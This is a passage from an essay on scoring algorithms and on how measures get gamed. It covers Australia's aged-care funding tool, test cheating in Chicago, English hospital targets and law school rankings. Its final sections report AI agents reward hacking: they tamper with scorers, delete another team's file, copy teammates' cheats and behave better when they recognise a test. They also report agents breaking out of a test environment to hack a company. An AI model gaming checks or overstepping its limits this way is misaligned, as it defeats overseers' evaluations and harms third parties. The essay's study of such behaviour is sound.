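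Counting overrides can also miss part of what professionals do. Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin observed a large urban police department and a criminal court, and found considerable resistance to predictive tools. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* summarises their work as showing that where staff did adopt the tools, discretion tended to move to less visible and less accountable parts of the work. For example, an official who decides how to record an offence may influence the score before a judge sees it. If the judge then followed every recommendation, the records would show no overrides.

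## An Australian care score that assessors cannot overrule

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has determined how much funding older Australians get from Support at Home, the national programme for care in people's own homes. A trained assessor interviews each applicant, but nobody involved in the assessment may choose a different funding level. By contrast, American judges and social workers can usually reject a score, though some need a supervisor's approval.

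### From an interview to a funding level

The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) describes the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) as a national digital system for deciding what older people need and which subsidised home services they can have. An assessor goes through its questions with the applicant, which can take up to three hours in a complex case. Officials told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that about 24% of assessments take place by phone, as The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports.

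The assessor records the answers and, where they call for it, uses one or more of 11 validated instruments, which are standard tests of such things as memory, mobility and depression. An algorithm then considers three things in turn. Officials listed them in briefing notes from October 2025, which are now public along with other internal documents in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026):

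1. what the person is able to do
2. how well the person's needs are already being met
3. "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complicated than that of other people with similar abilities and help

The result is a funding class, such as level 3 of the programme's eight, or a finding that the person does not qualify. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits.

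The programme's legal rules spell out the first two steps. They do not include the third step's regression equations, which are weighted sums much like e-rater's. Someone who read the rules in October 2025 could therefore follow most of the method but could not work out the result for a person with compounding factors.

Assessors can also type comments, but the algorithm does not use them. Suppose an applicant's husband does all the lifting at home and is about to have a back operation. The assessor can mention this in the support plan, the written advice on which services to arrange, but it will not affect the funding unless one of the set questions covers it. As in Meehl's broken leg example, the assessor knows a relevant fact that the formula leaves out, but here the assessor is not allowed to change the result.

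A second official, the assessment delegate, formally makes the decision. Senator David Pocock asked what delegates were for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary at the department, said they checked that assessors had filled in the tool properly. "The outcome of the algorithm is not the decision taken by the assessor," she said. On her account, the assessor's decision is to run the algorithm and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately.

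Assessors are responsible only for gathering the information, though skilled interviewing may matter a great deal to the result. The algorithm alone combines the information into a funding level, and an assessor who thinks the level is wrong has no authority to overrule it.

### How assessors lost the override

The department began building prototypes of the tool in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors used it on actors playing older people and could override the result. A three-month national trial followed in April 2023. It produced 22,002 assessments, which the department wanted mainly for refining its funding classes.

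The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the trial data. Taylor Fry mainly assessed whether the data could support a classification that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining anyone's funding. It called such a period prudent before full use, and noted that the department might keep a human making the final decision. The review's scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to remove that person. Taylor Fry understood that the department would test the model substantially and use the results to help decide how much responsibility people kept.

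The government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Greg Pugh, the senior official responsible for home support, told the Senate hearing that the decision was "made by government" through the normal budget process. He could not say when officials had first briefed the government on using an algorithm.

The change reached assessors very late. The department was due to release a new edition of its assessment manual on 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. The department said that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets fixed criteria for each class and does not allow assessors to choose a different class. There was no exception for First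 Nations people, although assessors could choose culturally appropriate instruments during the interview.

The software apparently still had an override function. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, an assessor who used it would have to enter a reason, and officials would monitor its use and follow up with the organisations that employ assessors. These organisations had good reason to comply because they work under government contracts, worth $1.5 billion over five years according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*.

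Officials expected to be asked how anyone could know the algorithm was right if they were "removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". They planned to answer that the algorithm was based on data from more than 22,000 assessments, that assessors still used clinical judgement when they filled in the tool, and that the department would monitor the results. Their answer mentioned no test of the algorithm on new cases, and Taylor Fry had not examined the modelling.

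### The government's reasons

Pugh told the senators that "the old system wasn't working". Assessors had so much discretion that people with similar needs got very different packages depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20 to 25% of packages were at the highest of the four old levels, but the share was as high as 60% in some jurisdictions. Pugh added that some people had received more funding than they needed, and that $4 billion in unspent funds had built up.

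These figures are good evidence that something was wrong, but they don't show what caused it. Some of the regional difference could reflect older or sicker populations. People may also leave money unspent because they can't find a care worker or are saving it for an emergency. Still, a gap between 25% and 60% is hard to explain by need alone. A fixed formula also guarantees that two people with the same answers get the same class.

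Money is also short. In October 2025 a Senate committee counted over 200,000 people waiting for a package or an assessment. Its report, *Aged care service delivery*, called on the government to work towards ending the rationing of packages. While rationing lasts, a more generous package for one applicant can mean a longer wait for another. Suppose $100 million pays for 5,000 packages averaging $20,000. If assessors use their discretion to raise the average by 10%, the same money pays for about 4,545 packages, and about 455 more people have to wait.

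This is a serious argument for controlling the total that assessors can award, but a weaker one for forbidding every exception, since a small, capped reserve for unusual cases would cost the government little. Past comparisons of formulas with experts also give the government some support, but in those comparisons researchers checked both against known outcomes.

The consistency has limits too. Two assessors may still record different answers for the same person, especially if one visits the home and the other phones. An assessor who expects the formula to give too little also has a reason to slightly overstate the person's needs. No public evidence shows whether or how often this happens, but it would be much harder to detect than an open override with a written reason.

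### Objections

Assessors say the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement, and hundreds of older people report being downgraded, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). In the House of Representatives on 9 February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, 2026). According to the headline of HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026), Rae maintained that the algorithm does not replace assessors, and workers disputed this. Both sides have a point, because assessors still do the interviews but no longer decide the result.

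Lynda Henderson, who helped to design the tool, felt "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm, according to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*. Her complaint is about how the government uses the tool, and she may still think its questions are good. The article recommends keeping the algorithm as a guide that assessors can override when circumstances warrant.

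Some of the most worrying complaints concern people whose condition is worsening quickly. In *Senate Speech*, Senator Paul Scarr described someone with motor neurone disease, a fatal condition that progressively weakens the muscles, who asked for more support and was assigned less. The charity MND Australia wants assessors to be able to override decisions that are clearly wrong. It also cites a professional society of geriatricians, which considers the algorithm not clinically robust.

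The partner of someone with a brain tumour writes in a petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, that the old system put the person on level 3 of four. The algorithm put them on level 3 of eight, with a fraction of the support, and they could no longer afford the physiotherapy that helps the person stay on their feet.

Cases like these show how much a funding class can matter, but they are also the most likely to reach a senator or a newspaper, so they are weak evidence of how the tool treats most applicants. Some of the harm also comes from the queue. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) mentions a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during the ten-month wait that the algorithm had treated as acceptable. Either a better priority category or more packages might have helped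 him. The petition cites a finding by the television programme Four Corners that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care they had already qualified for. Those deaths happened before Support at Home began, so the loss of the override cannot explain them.

The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) likewise lists flaws in the tool alongside other problems, such as long waits, higher prices and the payments that older people must make themselves. The Inspector-General warns that together these problems are "all too often accelerating decline".

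Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* argues that although each of the 11 instruments is validated, their errors compound when assessors use them together. If each instrument had a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error would be about 19% with four instruments and 43% with all 11. The real problem is probably smaller than the 43% figure suggests. Few applicants can have needed all 11 instruments, since fewer than 3% in the 2023 trial completed the depression scale or either of the two incontinence scales. An error also does not necessarily change the funding class, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Even so, validating each instrument separately does not show that the algorithm assigns the right class.

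### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation in April 2026. At first it covered complaints about the assessment system but not the algorithm. Critics found this distinction close to absurd, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). The Ombudsman published the results on 26 October, and EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives the main findings.

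The Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how the answers led to it. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme that had demanded welfare repayments from people who often did not owe them. One was that people affected by automated decisions should be able to seek review and get a plain-language explanation, and that agencies should publish the business rules and algorithms. The other was that a body should monitor and audit such decisions.

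The Ombudsman wrote that, without more openness, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, in an email of 19 October 2025, a departmental official had said that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The two statements are compatible, because the official meant that the formula was simple enough for an expert to follow, while the Ombudsman meant that people outside the department had not been given enough of it to do so.

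The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce an assessment. Reproducing an assessment is a good practical test, because a long, accurate description can still leave out a weight that changes the result.

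In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The later assessments are probably the stronger evidence, since they reflect ordinary practice and may have served as the trial period that Taylor Fry recommended. But adjusting the algorithm to fit more data does not show that its results are right.

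### How often the score is wrong

The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or estimate how many people had received wrong results. The finding of unreasonable administration therefore concerns authority and openness, and would stand even if the algorithm were more accurate than the assessors.

Review requests are the closest public data on errors. Applicants have 28 days to ask for a review. By the April hearing the department had registered about 800 requests and finished 181 reviews, of which 24 (13%) led to a different decision. If assessments continued at the pace of 2024–25, there would have been more than 80,000 in those five months, so only about 1% led to a request. Critics could still present the 13% as a high error rate, while the minister has insisted that complaints are minimal.

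Neither percentage measures how often the algorithm is wrong. People who ask for a review are more likely to have been badly treated, which pushes the first figure up. Many frail people will not challenge a government decision within four weeks, even if it is wrong, which keeps the second figure down. The 800 requests also covered decisions by assessment organisations in general, not only funding classes. A reviewer who has to apply the same fixed criteria can presumably correct a wrong answer in the assessment, but cannot raise the class on the grounds that the formula produced an unreasonable result.

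It is just as uncertain whether assessors would do better. They would sometimes know about the husband's back operation, but regional differences under the old system suggest that they also applied different standards. Studies elsewhere have found that when professionals override a score, they sometimes correct its mistakes and sometimes add new ones.

The ban makes it harder to count how often assessors' exceptions are right, as Meehl proposed, because someone has to record the exceptions first. Officials could not tell the senators how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's result. Assessors could record the class they would have chosen, even without the power to award it. Independent clinicians could then reassess a random sample of applicants without seeing the assessor's choice or the algorithm's.

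### Planned changes

In June 2026, the government changed how errors in an assessment can be corrected, and the opposition introduced a bill to restore assessors' power to overrule the score. HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026) names Senator Anne Ruston as the bill's champion. According to the petition, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. The Senate Community Affairs References Committee has also been examining the whole programme since 4 November 2025 and is due to report on 24 November 2026, according to its *Support at Home Program* (2025) page.

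The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. That route might help someone with a rare, fast-moving disease, but a person with ordinary needs who is classified one level too low might not count as exceptional.

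The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority. It plans to publish the report in the first half of 2027, more than a year after the algorithm's decisions became binding.

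## What happens when a measure carries rewards

Australian assessors gain nothing when an applicant gets more funding, so they have little personal reason to raise a score. Teachers, hospital managers and law school deans often do have a reason, because their pay, job or reputation depends on a number they can influence. When the number rises, they may have done better work, or they may have falsified records, neglected something nobody measures, or started to care more about the number than about what it was meant to measure.

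In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, the British public services researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood argue that once a hospital's reported performance meets a target, neither the government nor the public can tell success from several kinds of failure. The best studies get around this by finding a second measurement that nobody had a reason to inflate.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

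Test results could affect the pay and jobs of American school staff around 2000. According to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, California offered teachers up to $25,000 each in schools whose scores rose a lot, and in some other states a school's entire staff might have to reapply for their jobs after years of terrible results. In 1996, Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and making pupils in some grades repeat the year if they scored below a cut-off.

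Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for teachers and administrators who had responded to the incentives attached to test scores by changing pupils' answers. One sign was a jump in a class's scores one year, followed by a fall the next, when the pupils had a different teacher. The other was an odd pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers on many pupils' sheets, or pupils who got the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong. Either sign can have an innocent explanation. A very good teacher also produces a jump, and pupils who have learned the same wrong method make the same mistakes. So they looked for classes that were extreme on both signs.

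"Rotten Apples", a 2003 study of Chicago public schools by Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, estimated that teachers or administrators seriously cheated on standardized tests in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. The true figure could be higher, because a teacher who changed a few scattered answers would leave no obvious pattern. Cheating also responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

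In 2002 the school district let the two researchers test their method by giving more than 100 classes a second, closely supervised exam. The classes they suspected of cheating did much worse the second time, while classes that had made large gains without any suspicious answers kept their gains. The original scores alone could not have distinguished the cheats from the excellent teachers, and distrusting all large gains would have been unfair to the excellent teachers.

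Cheating on this scale can't explain much of a citywide rise in scores. If 5% of classes cheated and each gained a full school year as a result, the city's average would rise by only a twentieth of a year.

### Gains on one test but not another

Chicago's scores rose sharply after 1996, but Jacob found in a 2005 paper that younger pupils made no comparable gain on a state exam they also took, which had few consequences for them or their schools. His analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains on the rewarded test came from skills specific to it and from pupils trying harder. Teachers had also moved time away from science and social studies, and placed more children in special education.

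Daniel Koretz and colleagues found something similar in another American district in 1991. When the district switched to a new maths test, the average score of its third-graders fell by about half a school year. Within four years it had returned to its old level. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of classes, who did about half a year worse on it than pupils had when that test still counted. Teachers had apparently stopped preparing pupils for the old test and started preparing them for the new one.

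None of this requires dishonesty. A teacher who drills the kinds of question that come up every year may sincerely believe this is good teaching. The drilling resembles the multitask problem, in which paying for one task draws effort away from others.

Other evidence is more favourable to testing. Thomas Dee and Jacob used a national exam that carried no penalties to measure the effects of the No Child Left Behind Act, which extended penalties for poor results to every state. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-graders' maths scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. They found no gain in reading.

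David Deming and colleagues followed Texas pupils into adulthood, which is a better check on score gains than a second exam. The risk of receiving the lowest rating led schools to raise their pupils' scores, and those pupils were later more likely to finish a four-year degree and earned more at 25. Schools close to a higher rating produced no such benefit overall, and their low-scoring pupils later got less education and earned less. Some of these schools had apparently put weak pupils into special education so that their scores would not count.

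### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 the English government gave each hospital trust between zero and three stars, mainly for meeting targets such as maximum waiting times. Managers of trusts with no stars could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes this system as combining targets with "an element of terror", and argues that it rested on the assumptions that the measured part of health care could stand for the whole and that gaming did not matter.

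The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% by early 2004. LSE quotes the health policy writer Nicholas Timmins, who had "no doubt" that the approach worked in England by making managers concentrate on waits. Scotland had a similar health service but did not punish managers in this way. Carol Propper and colleagues compared the two countries and found in 2010 that the English targets had shortened waits for planned treatment relative to Scotland. They found no sign that hospitals had cut back on less closely monitored work or sent patients home in worse health.

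But some of the reported success was false. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of emergency patients left the department within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Patients may misremember, or count from when they walked in rather than when a clerk registered them, but 19 points is a big gap. Some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four hours began only when a patient came through the door.

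Ambulance services across the UK also had a target of reaching 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that England, the only country to make the target part of its star ratings, met it, while the others missed it by wide margins. This suggests that measuring response times without attaching consequences did little to improve them. However, inspectors found that about a third of the English services had "corrected" their records, often by changing times just over eight minutes to times just under.

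The eight-minute cut-off made this particularly tempting. If a crew arrives after eight minutes and five seconds, taking ten seconds off the record turns a failure into a success. If the government had judged services by their average response time, the same falsehood would have improved a service's average over 100 calls by a tenth of a second.

At the Bristol Eye Hospital, the waiting-time figures were correct, but patients still suffered. The target covered only new patients, so the hospital cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments to make room for them. According to a parliamentary committee, at least 25 patients lost some or all of their sight over two years as a result. The harm came to light through clinicians' reports about patients the target left out, and checking the hospital's figures would not have revealed it.

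Bevan and Hood call a few health measures, such as waiting times, "dials" because they can be read directly. More measures, such as death rates, are "tin openers", which can make a good hospital look bad or a bad one look good, so they should only prompt an investigation. An even larger part of health care, including much of its clinical quality, had no usable data. Targets inevitably draw attention to the dials.

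### Infections in intensive care

Doctors often treat very ill patients through a central line, a tube into a large vein. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube and cause infections, which kill many people. In 2003 Peter Pronovost and colleagues began a project in Michigan that asked intensive care staff to follow five steps, such as washing their hands, cleaning the skin with a particular antiseptic and removing lines that patients no longer needed. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. Each unit counted its infections and regularly saw its own results, but nobody lost money or a job because of the results.

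In the 103 units that reported data, the average fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of use to 1.4 within a year and a half. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months.

The project had no comparison group, and later research in England makes its effect look less certain. When English hospitals adopted a similar programme in stages, infections fell by about 60% in adult units. But rates were already falling in units that had not yet joined, so much of the improvement probably had other causes. Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues watched how English units collected their figures and found that the units counted infections differently. The researchers attributed this mostly to differences in ordinary practice, such as how often a unit sent blood for testing, and found little deliberate cheating.

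In 2008 Medicare, the US health programme for older people, stopped paying hospitals the extra cost of treating these infections. Grace Lee and colleagues found that this financial penalty had no measurable effect on infection rates. The penalty was small, so the result doesn't prove that a bigger one would fail, but the Michigan units had reported a large improvement without any penalty.

### Law schools and their rank

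*US News & World Report*, an American magazine, began ranking law schools regularly in 1990. For many years, 40% of a school's score came from surveys of its reputation and 25% from admissions figures, mainly students' grades and their results on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed 137 administrators and professors about the rankings' effects. They concluded that most schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their position and that many spent heavily on doing so, according to ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says*.

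The ranking originally counted only full-time students' test results, so some schools moved weaker applicants into part-time programmes. Some gave their unemployed graduates temporary jobs around the time the magazine counted how many were employed. Others moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high LSAT scores. This last tactic is harder to call gaming, because it did bring in students with higher scores.

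A ranking also makes schools compete harder than a fixed target would. *Rating the rankings* (Contexts, 2009) explains that one school can rise only if another falls, so schools put substantial resources into improving their numbers whether or not students benefit. The average rank would stay the same even if every school spent an extra million dollars on improving its numbers.

Using admissions data from 1996 to 2003, Sauder and Lancaster found in *Do Rankings Matter?* that a school's rank affected where students applied and whom schools admitted. For some schools, a drop in rank led to weaker applicants, which lowered the rank further. Small differences between schools, some due to chance, could therefore grow into real ones. The ranking may become more accurate over time because it has helped create the differences it reports.

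Interviews are good evidence of how people gamed the ranking and how they felt about it, but weaker evidence of how much it harmed legal education. No study had a comparison group of similar law schools without a ranking. Applicants also benefited, because the rankings gave them more public information about which schools found their graduates work.

### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the law school research to illustrate *value capture*. This happens when people or institutions with rich, still-developing values enter a setting that offers a simpler version of those values, usually a number, and come to base their decisions on that version instead. An applicant who once wondered whether to study environmental law or live near family may end up just choosing the highest-ranked school that admits them.

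Nguyen's *The Score* (2026) examines why scores are enjoyable in games but often oppressive at work. PRINT Magazine's *Best of Design Matters* (2026) describes the book as an account of how metrics, from grades to likes, quietly change what people value. A chess player takes on a goal for an evening and drops it when the game ends, but a dean cannot so easily drop the school's rank, which someone else designed for thousands of people. Nguyen thinks people lose something when they adopt even a decent metric as their goal, because they stop working out what matters in their own lives.

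However, the deans are doubtful examples of value capture. Many of them kept their own values and disliked the rankings, but followed them under pressure from students, donors and university presidents who followed them too. In 2022 Yale's law school stopped supplying data to the magazine, and Harvard and dozens of others did the same, which suggests that their leaders could still distinguish a school's rank from its quality. Yale risked little by leaving, since it had been ranked first for decades. To find out whether someone's values have changed, a researcher would need to see how that person acts once the reward is gone.

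A simple goal can also be an improvement. Someone who counts steps may walk more than someone with a rich but vague intention to be healthy, and can stop counting once walking is a habit. Before rankings existed, some applicants presumably relied on family connections and old reputations rather than careful thought about their values. Nguyen's argument is strongest for people who would reject the metric if they thought about it, but have stopped thinking about it.

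### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of pull requests each engineer got accepted per month. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues usually review before it is accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from before and after the announcement.

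The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. On their preferred estimate, AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, and the researchers could not tell whether AI caused it.

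He and colleagues made four checks for gaming.

| Check | What they found |
|---|---|
| Did output jump when the target was announced? | Only slightly; it rose when each developer began using AI |
| Did developers split their work into smaller pieces? | No; the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines |
| Did they add mostly routine work? | No; new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total |
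| Did they work longer? | A little; extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain |

These checks make it unlikely that developers gamed the count without AI, but they are weaker evidence against gaming with AI. A developer who wanted a higher count could have asked the new tool for unnecessary changes. Output would then also have risen when that developer started using AI, and the changes could have been long, since AI produces extra lines easily. The researchers accept that none of the checks measures what the added code achieved.

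The target also left out code review. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Because there were about three times as many pull requests, people still commented on more of them in total than before. But on these figures, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

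Automated reviewers took over much of the checking, and the company saw no sudden drop in quality. For example, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly. This may mean much of the human review had been unnecessary, but it may also be too early to tell, because poorly understood code can cause trouble years later. He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, with unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code. In its older code, the gain was small and not statistically significant.

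According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 report on research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, coding activity per release more than doubled. Some of the extra activity may have gone into better releases or into work not yet released. Still, a company that counted only code changes would have greatly overestimated what its customers received.

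### AI systems that optimise a learned score

Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding them for a high score. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when this training goes too far.

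Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so a large reward model took their place and supplied the "true" score. The researchers trained smaller reward models to imitate it and optimised answers against those. The imitation's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. When the program simply generated n answers and kept the one that the imitation scored highest, the change in the true score followed

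true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the chatbot would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. The first term is the benefit of selection and the second is the damage from the imitation's errors. The true score peaks when d is α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For this method, d² is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, the result is:

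| Answers to choose from | d | Change in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers, and the decline after the peak is slow. Reinforcement learning, the more common training method, produced a somewhat different curve that also rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more training data gave a higher peak. The experiment could not show how real people would have rated the answers, but it did measure the true score past its peak, which a school or hospital can almost never do.

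### Agents that cheat

Developers now also train AI agents on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Such checks avoid the errors of a learned reward model, but an agent may still find a way to pass them without doing the task, which AI researchers call *reward hacking*.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

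| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the order of the top two models means little, but the difference between 1% and 60% is far too large to be chance. Training capable agents therefore does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating. But a low cheating rate on a test does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. According to InternetUA's report on the Gray Swan results (2026), in July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

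Cheating rates are scores too, and developers now have a reason to lower them. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models cannot memorise them from training data, but this would not stop a model from behaving better whenever it recognises a test. Cheating rates also depend on how much of the cheating is detected. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in records of agents' reasoning and actions, and treats its results as lower bounds because the model may miss cases.

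Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The effect carried over to a new problem, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents with an accepted cheat in their earlier record and 32% among agents whose record had been empty.

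The 33% figure shows how much agents' behaviour depends on what they believe will count as success. The instruction implied that the tests were the goal, so some agents may have taken it literally. That explanation is less plausible for the agents who copied a rejected cheat. Catching individual cheats may not be enough if other agents can still read the record of them.

### Famous problems as a benchmark

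AI companies have also competed to solve famous problems in mathematics. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, objected to this in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration that Tao (2026) published on their behalf. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they call solving problems only a "tool and proxy" for understanding and warn that mass-producing answers could harm the field.

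If the proofs are correct, nobody has gamed anything here. The medallists argue that a solution used to be a reliable sign of a new idea and of the work that followed, as other mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying the idea until students could learn it. If a machine supplies the solution and nobody does the rest, mathematicians may not gain the understanding that used to come with it. This resembles the causal mechanism described earlier, in which a proxy changes but the thing it stood for does not.

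Several replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) and elsewhere question how much of this is new. The mathematician Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by their paper and citation counts. Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, notes that mathematicians themselves chose seven problems and attached a million-dollar prize to each. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they do not fully understand, and that working out what a machine's proof means could become part of their job.

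The declaration is a warning from people who know the field very well, but it offers no measurements of harm. One concern it raises is about students, who develop their skills by working on problems. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11, starting with a case that Leonhard Euler had settled more than 200 years earlier. Gowers failed but learned a lot, without knowing that this case had already been proved. People can evidently still learn from a solved problem if they want to work on it, but it is harder to predict whether young mathematicians will want to when a machine can give them the answer.

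### Muller's case against metrics

The historian Jerry Muller made the best-known general case against attaching rewards to measures in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018). He criticises what he calls metric fixation, which combines three beliefs: that standardised numbers can replace judgement based on experience, that publishing them makes institutions accountable, and that rewarding or punishing people by them is the best way to motivate them. Muller accepts measurement itself and praises the Michigan infection project, in which professionals used the figures to improve their own work, but he thinks measures usually go wrong when outsiders attach money or reputation to them.

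The Chicago answer sheets, the ambulance records and the law schools' temporary jobs all fit this view, as does Medicare's penalty, which achieved nothing measurable. But the English waiting times do not fit it well. Ministers imposed those targets, published the results and threatened managers' jobs, and patients were treated sooner than they otherwise would have been. Ambulance services elsewhere in the UK had the same target without the star ratings, and missed it. In Texas, the threat of the lowest rating even seems to have raised some pupils' earnings as adults. Rewards and penalties therefore cannot be the whole explanation for why measures fail.

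Control over the records seems to matter at least as much. Chicago's teachers handled the answer sheets, and ambulance services recorded their own response times. Michigan's staff also counted infections themselves, but they faced no penalty, so they had little to gain from hiding any. The danger comes from combining high stakes with control over the evidence. An institution can reduce it by lowering the stakes or by having someone else do the measuring, as Chicago did when it retested its classes.

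The Bristol target covered too little of the hospital's work, and the quickest way to meet it was to take appointments from patients it left out. Accurate records would not have helped those patients. The measures that worked better made good work the easiest way to improve the number. An intensive care team can reduce infections by washing hands and removing unnecessary catheters, which takes little away from other patients. A law school, however, can raise its rank faster by using money to attract students with high scores than by teaching better, because teaching counts for little in the formula.

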